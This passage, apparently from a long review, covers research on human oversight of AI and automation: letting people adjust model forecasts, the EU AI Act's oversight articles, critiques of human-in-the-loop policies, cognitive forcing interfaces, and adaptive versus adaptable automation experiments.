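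Being allowed to make limited changes to the model's output raised the share of people who chose to use it from 51.1% to 73.9%. Among those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Changes allowed | Average error with charts | Average error without charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
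| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Errors were lower with the charts in every row, but not significantly, and the benefit of being able to make changes didn't depend on the charts. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. So an explanation may help a little, but in this study it didn't replace the right to adjust.

The experiment may not have been a fair test of the charts. Participants saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the model in general rather than explaining any particular forecast. Nobody checked whether participants studied them.

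Even the best group's average error, 96.6, was higher than the model's stated average of 80. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so some people can improve on a model when they see its output. But most of the 165 participants who saw the predictions and could change them didn't beat the model.

### When a little control helps, and when it only buys acceptance

Dietvorst and colleagues view these results optimistically, because people who reject models that would help them will use them if given a small right to make changes, with little loss of accuracy. A more suspicious reading is that an almost worthless right persuades people to accept a system without giving them any better reason to do so. Gubaydullina and colleagues cite a literature review suggesting that even the illusion of freedom might overcome algorithm aversion, which would add to this concern.

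The right reading depends largely on whether the model is more accurate than its users. Suppose 100 planners forecast project finish dates, and their own forecasts are wrong by an average of 20 days. Of these planners, 40 use the model if they can't change its forecasts, and 70 use it if they can change each forecast by up to 2 days. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average error across all 100 planners.

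| Arrangement | Model's error is 15 days | Model's error is 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Small changes allowed, which add 1 day of error | 17.2 | 24.2 |
| Small changes allowed, which remove 2 days of error | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With the better model, the right to make changes helps even though the planners use it badly. Thirty more planners gain 5 days of accuracy each, or 150 days in all, while the 70 who make changes lose 1 day each. In general, the right reduces the average error if:

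extra users × model's advantage over them > all users × error added by their changes

With the worse model, the 30 extra users add 150 days of error in total. Even perfect use of the 2-day allowance removes only 140, so the planners would be better off without the right to make changes. A small allowance attracts as many users as a large one but can't correct a bad model. A larger allowance could make the right worthwhile. If unlimited changes let those 70 planners reduce the model's error from 25 days to 18, the average error across all 100 would be 18.6 days.

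The example assumes that all planners forecast equally well. If the better forecasters are the ones who refuse to use a model whose forecasts they can't adjust, persuading them to use it improves accuracy less.

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the participants, whose own forecasts had errors about 6 percentiles larger when they relied on them. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same student-score task but removed the model's advantage. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between estimates from the model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimates unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them change the estimates raised this by 7 percentage points.

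Since the two sources were equally good, choosing the model more often couldn't improve accuracy, and participants' changes slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants nevertheless felt more confident in their forecasts when they could change them (48 out of 100, compared with 41 when they couldn't).

Participants also failed to catch the model's worst mistakes. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest, and their changes to the bad estimates were smaller. This is understandable, because people can correct a model's errors only if something reveals them, and participants had the same nine facts as the model. Both would underestimate a student who did much better than those facts suggested.

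None of these experiments gave people a model that was clearly worse at forecasting than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues say that people might refuse to use a much less accurate model, even if they could change its forecasts. The suspicious reading is therefore a warning about what could happen, but it is reasonable because people were insensitive to the limits on how much they could change. A company that wants customers to accept its system could let them make tiny changes at almost no cost, and a rise in use wouldn't show whether the system was worth using.

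### From forecasts to drafts

These experiments all concern numbers, and several of their features have no obvious counterpart in text from a language model. Participants knew the model's average error before they chose, but nobody can give the employee such a figure for drafts to her client, because there is no single correct draft to compare them with. The model's whole logic could also be shown in six charts, which is not possible for a language model.

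A limit on changes is also hard to define for text. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles always has a small effect, but changing a single word from "will" to "may" turns a promise into a possibility. Tight limits would be a mistake wherever the writer has information that the model lacks, such as a client's request to hear bad news by phone. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same exception for forecasters with important information of their own, whose large changes can improve accuracy.

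In most of the experiments, people committed to a model before seeing any of its forecasts, whereas the employee can read a draft before deciding whether to use it. She can also nearly always edit the draft, so the contrast between outputs people can edit and outputs they can't seldom arises in ordinary writing. It does arise when a program sends replies by itself. None of these studies tested whether the right to change a few words would make people more willing to use such a program, or whether it would improve the messages.

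People may also modify text less often than forecasts. Participants in Zurich changed 63% of the forecasts they received, while the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues usually kept the AI's paragraph unchanged. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and a paragraph may need no changes. Still, the right to edit could make people comfortable using an assistant even if they send most of its drafts as written.

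## What it takes for a person to remain the primary decision-maker

An employee who sends AI drafts almost unread risks an awkward conversation with a client, but the same habit in a clinician approving treatments could harm a patient. Lawmakers have therefore begun to demand that people effectively oversee high-stakes AI systems, not merely have the right to reject their suggestions.

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a treatment for each patient, and nobody acts on it until a clinician signs the recommendation. She signs all 120 of the day's recommendations, spending about five seconds on each.

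This arrangement is called *human-in-the-loop*, which usually means that a person takes part in every decision before it takes effect. In a *human-on-the-loop* arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. On the ten-level scale, a system that waits for approval (level 5) is human-in-the-loop, and one that acts unless somebody vetoes it (level 6) is human-on-the-loop. Some writers draw the line elsewhere. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes human-in-the-loop as keeping people able to intervene in every decision cycle, which could include level 6.

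Both terms describe the person's position in a process. Neither tells us whether someone in that position would catch a mistake.

### Authority and control in the clinician's case

The clinician has decision authority because no treatment starts without her signature, but she could still lack any of the other requirements for effective control.

| What effective control requires | How the clinician might lack it |
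|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the recommendation but not the patient's kidney results |
| Skill | She has never treated this condition without the system |
| Time | Checking a case takes four minutes, and she has five seconds |
| Freedom to override | Each refusal means a written report and a call from her manager |

Checking all 120 cases at four minutes each would take eight hours, but she spends ten minutes. Unless she already knows the patients, she authorises their treatments without controlling which treatments they get.

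If she examined each patient that morning and chose a treatment herself, five seconds is enough to see that the system agrees. Her speed is therefore evidence of weak control but not proof. Her agreement rate is no better a guide, because if the system is right in 98% of cases, an ideal reviewer would also sign about 118 of the 120. A more direct test would be to add invented patients to her queue, with recommendations the hospital knows are wrong, and count how many she refuses.

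*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar account of when oversight works. The overseer needs causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the danger and choose that action), self-control (the ability to pay attention and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to avert the harm). Causal power rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer, for example if supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

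Fitting intentions also matter, because a clinician whose pay depends on the number of signatures could have all the time and knowledge she needs and still sign everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can encourage better intentions by making the work motivating, though they may not be able to stop someone with a conflict of interest.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. On this view, the clinician isn't responsible for an error she had no time to find, even though she signed the form. She may still deserve some blame for agreeing to sign under those conditions, and whoever set her schedule may deserve some too.

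### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
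- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

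*Article 26*, also in the Commission's edition, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Together, the two articles cover information, skill and the authority to override. Neither mentions time, although "necessary support" might include it. The clinician's hospital could therefore train her, explain the system to her and give her a button to reject its suggestions, but allow her only five seconds per patient.

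The clause on automation bias may also be too weak, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. People who knew that an autocomplete system was biased still moved towards its opinions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is one such cause, and the hospital, not the company that built the system, controls it.

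None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses, and medical devices among the products. If the clinician's system is part of a medical device, her hospital probably has until August 2028 to comply.

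The Annex III rules were originally due in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

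His argument has two steps. He first claims that people can't provide the oversight that the policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone rubber-stamp the output, and officials who are given real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

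Green thinks overseeing an algorithm is inherently difficult. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, especially if the algorithm's reasoning is unclear. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

He then argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt, because officials can answer every objection by pointing to the person in charge, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

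Human oversight can obscure the question of whether a tool is good enough to use. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the score has no purpose if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

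Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency can use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Sterz and colleagues answer that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Better designs may also help. In one, the system produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This makes decisions more accurate on some tasks, but it does so by preventing the person from choosing anything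 outside the set, so the result is as much evidence for Green's doubts about discretion as against them.

Another possible reply is that average accuracy is the wrong standard. Article 14 aims to prevent harm, and a reviewer who needlessly delays ten treatments but stops one fatal overdose may be worth having. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer in some settings, but only if there is evidence that she would stop the overdose.

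Green's claim that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping, but his claim about false reassurance is harder to rebut. Article 14 goes further than most of the policies he studied, because it calls for effective oversight and mentions automation bias. Unlike his proposal, however, it does not itself require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

### Intervenability

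People can stay in charge of a system without checking every output. Herrmann proposes *intervenability* as a design requirement for systems that mostly run without people. An intervention is an unplanned action by a user that temporarily changes what an automated process does. A system has intervenability if its interface lets people see when to intervene, choose among suitable interventions, and easily start, end or revise them.

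A truck's automatic braking system may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers turn it off and then forget to turn it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it resumes and notifies the driver. An emergency stop is a poor substitute because restarting afterwards can be slow and costly, which tempts people to let a faulty process continue.

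An intervention is also temporary. Someone who wants a stronger coffee can adjust the machine for one cup without changing the strength for the next person. If nearly everyone makes the same adjustment, somebody should change the default setting.

Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they require, based mainly on how much planning they need. His examples for ordering and delivering goods include these:

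| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses or rejects a decision | Delays one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Changes the decision in the current case | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data or rules for the current case | Removes the priority status of certain goods |
| 4 | Changes rules to see what happens | Avoids a road to test whether rush-hour deliveries get faster |
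| 5 | Changes rules for certain future cases | Delays a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Intervenes in several connected processes | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

This suggests more options for the clinician than signing or refusing each recommendation. She could change a dose for one patient, or suspend one kind of recommendation for a week while the laboratory recalibrates a faulty instrument. The suspension could prevent dozens of errors that she would otherwise have to catch one at a time.

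Herrmann's account is conceptual, so it provides no experimental evidence that people intervene at the right moments. It also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Herrmann wants them to monitor the system only on specific occasions, because constant checking would defeat the purpose of automation. But a clinician who seldom checks may not learn about the faulty instrument.

### Whether the person improves the result

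The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39). Schemmer and colleagues also use this strict comparison, against the better of the two, as their standard for appropriate reliance. The pairs did usually outperform people working alone. A hospital whose clinicians now work unaided therefore has reason to expect better decisions if they use AI, but it can't assume that those decisions will be better than the AI's own.

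Human-AI pairs lost accuracy when they made decisions, such as classifying images. They did significantly better when they created content, with a small gain on average, but only about a tenth of the 370 results involved creation, too few to establish that the gain is real. Drafting may suit pairs better because a person can keep the good parts of an AI's text and rewrite the rest, whereas they usually have to accept or reject a diagnosis whole.

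Pairs tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also good at recognising wrong advice about it. As AI systems overtake people at more kinds of decision, more pairs will be in the second situation. The experiments ended in mid-2023, so they mostly tested systems much weaker than today's.

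Newer experiments suggest that how an AI presents its answer can change the result, but the effect varies by task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people scored 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, depending on what accompanied its answer. None of the additions significantly improved on the answer alone. People who read a language model's explanations found the right solution in only 16.2% of cases where the AI was wrong.

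On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, similar explanations worked well:

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
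| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, and people who read them beat the AI by 12.5 points. Perhaps they could check a verbal argument against the question more easily than a description of a visual pattern. Each group had only 20 people, however. No group worked without AI, so the study can't show whether people with AI also beat people alone.

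People can feel better informed without making better decisions. In another of their studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### Making people think before they accept

If people accept wrong advice because they haven't thought about the case, an interface could make them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before revealing the AI's. This is called *cognitive forcing*.

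In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. People had to request the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Over-reliance here means following wrong advice, so this result alone doesn't show whether people also rejected more good advice.

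Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of error in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could request advice by pressing a key. They requested it in about 27% of cases and were more likely to follow it than when it appeared automatically. When the system was right, they were less accurate than with automatic advice, partly because they often didn't ask, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

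In another experiment, 86 people worked without AI, with immediate advice, and with delayed advice. With delayed advice, they first answered alone, saw the system's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. The table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Error | Immediate advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
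| Followed wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the system and saw no advice | Not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The delayed version seems to have reduced under-reliance, but its apparent reduction in over-reliance, from 21 errors to 9, is misleading. The 21 errors with immediate advice include mistakes that people would have made anyway. With delayed advice, those mistakes appear in a separate row because people never saw the system's verdict. Adding them back gives 28 wrong answers that matched the system's with delayed advice, compared with 21 with immediate advice.

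When errors were measured the same way in both versions, people with delayed advice made fewer errors if the system was right and more if it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, although the system was wrong in only three of the 40 cases each person saw in each version. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

This differs from the paper's conclusion that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Kokje and colleagues base that conclusion partly on how often people accepted the advice they saw. People who saw delayed advice had already disagreed with it, so they would naturally accept it less often than people who saw advice on every case, including the easy ones. Across all cases, people's final answers agreed with the system more often when advice came late. A message that appears only when the system disagrees may prompt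 people to look again, which is useful when the system is nearly always right.

The delay also added little work, because people had to make a second decision in only about 15% of cases. Kokje and colleagues recommend such designs for high-risk settings such as passport control, where they would prefer more scepticism. Their results support delaying advice to get more benefit from an accurate system, but not to protect against its mistakes.

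### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three other ways to make people more careful with advice from GPT-4o, a language model. Their 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice and then answered again. Answering alone first is a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment shows what the other measures add to it.

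One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the original advice with words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been less certain of its wording. The fourth group saw reasons for an answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work out what the model was recommending.

The table shows the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. "Unhelpful" advice includes a wrong answer given to someone who was already wrong. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show how often people would correctly follow or reject the advice if it were helpful in 50% or 90% of disagreements.

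| Type of advice | Followed helpful advice | Refused unhelpful advice | Right choices, 50% helpful | Right choices, 90% helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed helpful advice less often, though these declines could be due to chance. If the declines are real, highlighting improves people's choices overall only when the AI's advice is helpful in fewer than about 56% of disagreements, and implicit answers only when it is helpful in fewer than about 70%. Above those rates, they make choices worse.

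The reminder did best, but the evidence for it is fragile. Neither of its two improvements was significant separately. Only a ratio combining them was significant (*p* = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The reminder did not significantly improve that ratio for the bean jars. The researchers also expect people to start ignoring a message that never changes. None of the three interventions significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

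In the bean-jar task, the group with implicit answers had to finish a calculation to find the model's estimate. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. The increase in under-reliance here was clearly significant. Relative to the time they took for their first answer, these people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the group with ordinary advice. Many may have decided that working out the model's recommendation wasn't worth the effort.

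All three measures made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. In the LSAT task, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after they made the right one, so asking the clinician how sure she feels would be a poor way to find the cases that need a second look.

### Where to spend the clinician's attention

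The clinician doesn't have the eight hours she would need to think about all 120 recommendations. Suppose the hospital gives her two hours, enough to judge 30 cases properly. The system could send her the 30 recommendations it is least certain about, ask for her own choice of treatment first, and carry out the other 90 by itself.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a similar division of labour would have been on their visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI gave it a much higher probability than its second choice, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the same probabilities and decided every case themselves. They applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so the rule still needs a proper test.

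The rule raised accuracy mainly by stopping people from rejecting correct answers. It caught slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than people did on their own (31.2% versus 37.5%), because nobody reviews wrong answers that the AI gives with high confidence. For treatments, where one such mistake could kill someone, the hospital might reasonably accept lower average accuracy to catch more of them, or keep the rule and also send the clinician every recommendation for a dangerous drug.

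Under this arrangement, the clinician would be the primary decision-maker for 30 patients but not for the other 90. Her signature shouldn't appear on those 90 treatments. Responsibility for them would belong to whoever decided how certain the system must be before acting without her.

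## Who sets the level of automation, and what operators choose

Under the hospital's new arrangement, the system carries out 90 recommendations by itself and sends 30 to the clinician. The system therefore varies the level of automation from patient to patient. The clinician might prefer to decide which patients to review, and her manager might prefer one rule for every case. Engineers, mostly considering aircraft, control rooms and factories, have long disagreed about which of these approaches works best.

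### Fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation

Automation is fixed if its designers, or the organisation that installs it, set the level in advance and don't change it. The clinician would then sign every recommendation, however routine the case or long her queue. Adaptive automation might carry out more recommendations automatically as the queue grew. With adaptable automation, she could switch repeat prescriptions to automatic for an afternoon and switch them back when she had time. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot can adjust the level at any time.

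Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by what they change and by what triggers the change. The trigger might be a critical event, a physical sign of stress in the operator or a drop in their performance. Such signals are ambiguous. A clinician who slows down may be overloaded, or may have reached a patient who needs more time.

The review *Teaming with Technology* reports that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. It also warns that changes triggered by a person's performance can erode trust if unexplained or badly timed. For example, a clinician could easily take it as a reprimand if the system removed half her queue after a slow hour. Handovers are also risky. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses that pilots must stay aware of the situation while control passes between them and the automation.

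A system can also recommend a new level of automation and wait for the user to agree. The recommendation can influence how the work is divided, but the user keeps authority over both the division and the work itself.

### Arguments for and against user choice

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, start from how people delegate to each other. A manager can give a colleague a whole job or part of it, or spell out each step, and can change her mind halfway. People can rarely delegate to automation so flexibly. Miller and Parasuraman argue that they could if the person and the machine shared a model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones. They compare this model to a sports team's playbook, in which the name of a play stands for everything the players must do. Their prototype applied the idea to planning missions for uncrewed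 aircraft.

They expect several benefits from this flexibility, including better awareness of the situation, a more balanced workload and more accurate use of the automation. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) provided some early support in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, reporting better performance when people supervised several robots this way.

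Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, describe a 2022 review in which Gloria Calhoun argued that designers should prioritize adaptable automation. She worried that people may lose track of a system that changes by itself, or stop accepting it. She also found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation.

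The main objection to letting operators choose the level is that choosing is extra work, which tends to come when they are busiest. For this reason, a 2012 paper that Calhoun herself co-wrote concluded that a system that rebalances the workload automatically might be more effective. The other objection is that operators may choose badly because they don't know how well they are doing or which level would help them.

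### What people do with the choice

In *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation*, Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people ran a simulated work environment with up to six levels of automation. Most people rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved by a small step. About 95% used one level more than half the time. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale.

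This weakens one argument for adaptable automation. If the benefit comes from raising the level when workload increases and lowering it afterwards, people who settle on one level will mostly miss that benefit. Adaptable automation could still help by letting each person settle on a different level.

Forty people trained for three hours on a similar six-level simulation, with automation that was right either all the time or half the time. They then took a two-and-a-half-hour test in which it was right either all the time or 60% of the time. Again, most participants rarely switched levels, and most chose one that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them. Unreliable automation in the test lowered their performance and self-confidence. When the automation was reliable, they became complacent, meaning that they checked it too little. Its reliability during training had little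 effect on performance or complacency.

That result is slightly reassuring, since it suggests people can adjust after learning on a system better or worse than the one they end up using. The mode they learn in may matter more. In three other experiments, people chose repeatedly among four modes, from manual control to supervising the automation. Their choices depended more on which modes they had used before, and for how long, than on perceived performance, workload, trust or acceptance. So a hospital that trains its staff mostly in one mode may largely determine which mode they later choose, and a preference recorded in the first hour may not last.

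### Whether people do better when they choose

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, concluded that people perform better when somebody else sets the level. Their participants, all students, watched for lines on a screen and listened for tones in headphones, and had to pick out the short ones. Software that was right 90% of the time could help them in three ways:

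- *Second opinion:* students answered first, then saw the software's answer and could change their own.
- *Veto:* the software's answer stood unless the student rejected it within three seconds.
- *Split:* students had a second opinion for signals on the left and a veto for signals on the right.

Operators could also work without help. Hardly anyone used the split, although it was the middle of the range. Being intermediate evidently does not by itself make a level attractive, and this one required people to follow two procedures at once.

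The finding that assigned levels work better comes from comparing two separate experiments. In one, 36 students chose their level and could change it whenever they liked. In the other, 32 different students had to use either the second opinion or the veto throughout. Thropp and colleagues point to generally higher scores in the second experiment, but they did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, and their statistical tests only compare students within each one.

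The scores also suggest that students who could choose their level of automation chose too little help. Thropp and colleagues measured how well people told short signals from long ones, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Students assigned to the veto averaged 2.27, and those assigned to the second opinion averaged 1.77. Software that correctly identifies 90% of both short and long signals would score about 2.56 alone, so even the veto group would probably have done better, on average, if they had never used the veto. Yet students with a choice used the veto level only 30% of the time when they had one task and 41% when they had two.

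Thropp and colleagues suggest that people may not have recognised how much help they needed, that attending to the options was distracting, or that people preferred a style of working that wasn't the most effective. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to designers because better information about the software's accuracy could correct a bad choice but would not make choosing less distracting.

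The experiment was also meant to show that people who find it harder to direct their attention want more automation. In a questionnaire about an imaginary task, these people said they wanted more automation, but in the real task the difference was only a trend.

Letting operators choose how much a system explains doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about itself, but letting them choose the amount made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

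### A robot that adjusts its own speed

Berretta and colleagues compared all three arrangements by having participants assemble gearboxes with a robot arm, which held parts in place while they inserted shafts and bearings. In the fixed version, the robot always moved at 65% of its maximum speed. In the adaptable version, participants could press buttons for 30%, 65% or 100%. In the adaptive version, a camera tracked the participant's head and hands. The robot moved at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres.

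| Outcome | Fixed (10 people) | Adaptable (11 people) | Adaptive (6 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per gearbox | 446 seconds | 381 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Autonomy (1–5) | 1.17 | 2.45 | 2.22 |
| Absorption in the work (1–11) | 4.68 | 6.91 | 8.46 |
| Demands of the task (1–7) | 1.70 | 2.52 | 1.83 |

In these results, the adaptive and adaptable groups differed significantly only in time, though the adaptive version looks best apart from a slightly lower score for autonomy. As Berretta and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed robot was bound to be slow because it could never exceed 65% of its maximum speed. A higher speed setting might have closed much of the gap.

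The adaptive group had only six people, so one unusual participant could change the averages a good deal. The researchers also excluded four of the original 31 participants because they failed a check on whether they knew how the robot's speed was controlled. The results therefore describe people who noticed what the robot was doing, and real workers may not notice.

People with the buttons changed the speed only about once on average, which fits the rare switching in the control-room simulations. They rated the work as more demanding than the fixed group did, but their ratings were still low. Berretta and colleagues suggest that slightly higher demands may be welcome in a dull job.

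More surprisingly, people felt nearly as much autonomy when the robot adjusted itself. Berretta and colleagues suggest this is because people could still control it indirectly, by leaning in to slow it down and stepping back to speed it up. If so, the distinction between adaptive and adaptable automation depends partly on whether people understand what triggers the change. For example, a clinician can plan around a system that takes over routine cases when her queue passes 40, but only if she knows that rule.

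### Routine work and recovery from failure

The best level of automation may also depend on whether the automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that more automation tends to improve routine performance but makes people worse at coping with failures. Supporters of adaptable automation hope it can avoid this trade-off by keeping people involved while the machine does most of the work.

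Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested that hope at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. Sixteen employees each spent ten hours in the experiment, learning and then running a simulated chemical plant. They had to keep the tanks' levels, temperature and concentrations within limits while customers changed their orders and pumps developed faults. They used four modes:

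- *Manual:* the person operated every pump, valve and heater.
- *Intermediate:* the software suggested corrections, and carried out those that the person confirmed.
- *Adaptable:* the person could hand over some or all of four groups of tasks to the software.
- *Automatic:* the software did everything unless the person took over.

The table shows how many seconds per minute at least one measurement was outside its limits.

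| Mode | Minute before an order changed | Minute after production restarted | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The first and last columns show the trade-off. Adaptable automation came close to full automation in routine work, but after a fault it did worse than the intermediate mode. Le Blanc and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they concluded that adaptable automation fulfils only half of its promise. In an earlier experiment with 101 students, they had found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate modes, but those students had received little training.

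There is little evidence here for the usual explanation of poor recovery, that people lose track of a process they aren't controlling. On questions about recent events, asked while the simulation was paused, people scored 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic mode. Part of the delay may have come from having to take back control of a pump on automatic before adjusting it.

The figures also allow a rough calculation of which mode is best overall. Let *f* be the share of minutes that follow a fault, and treat the first column as normal running:

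average time out of range = (1 − *f*) × time in normal running + *f* × time after a fault

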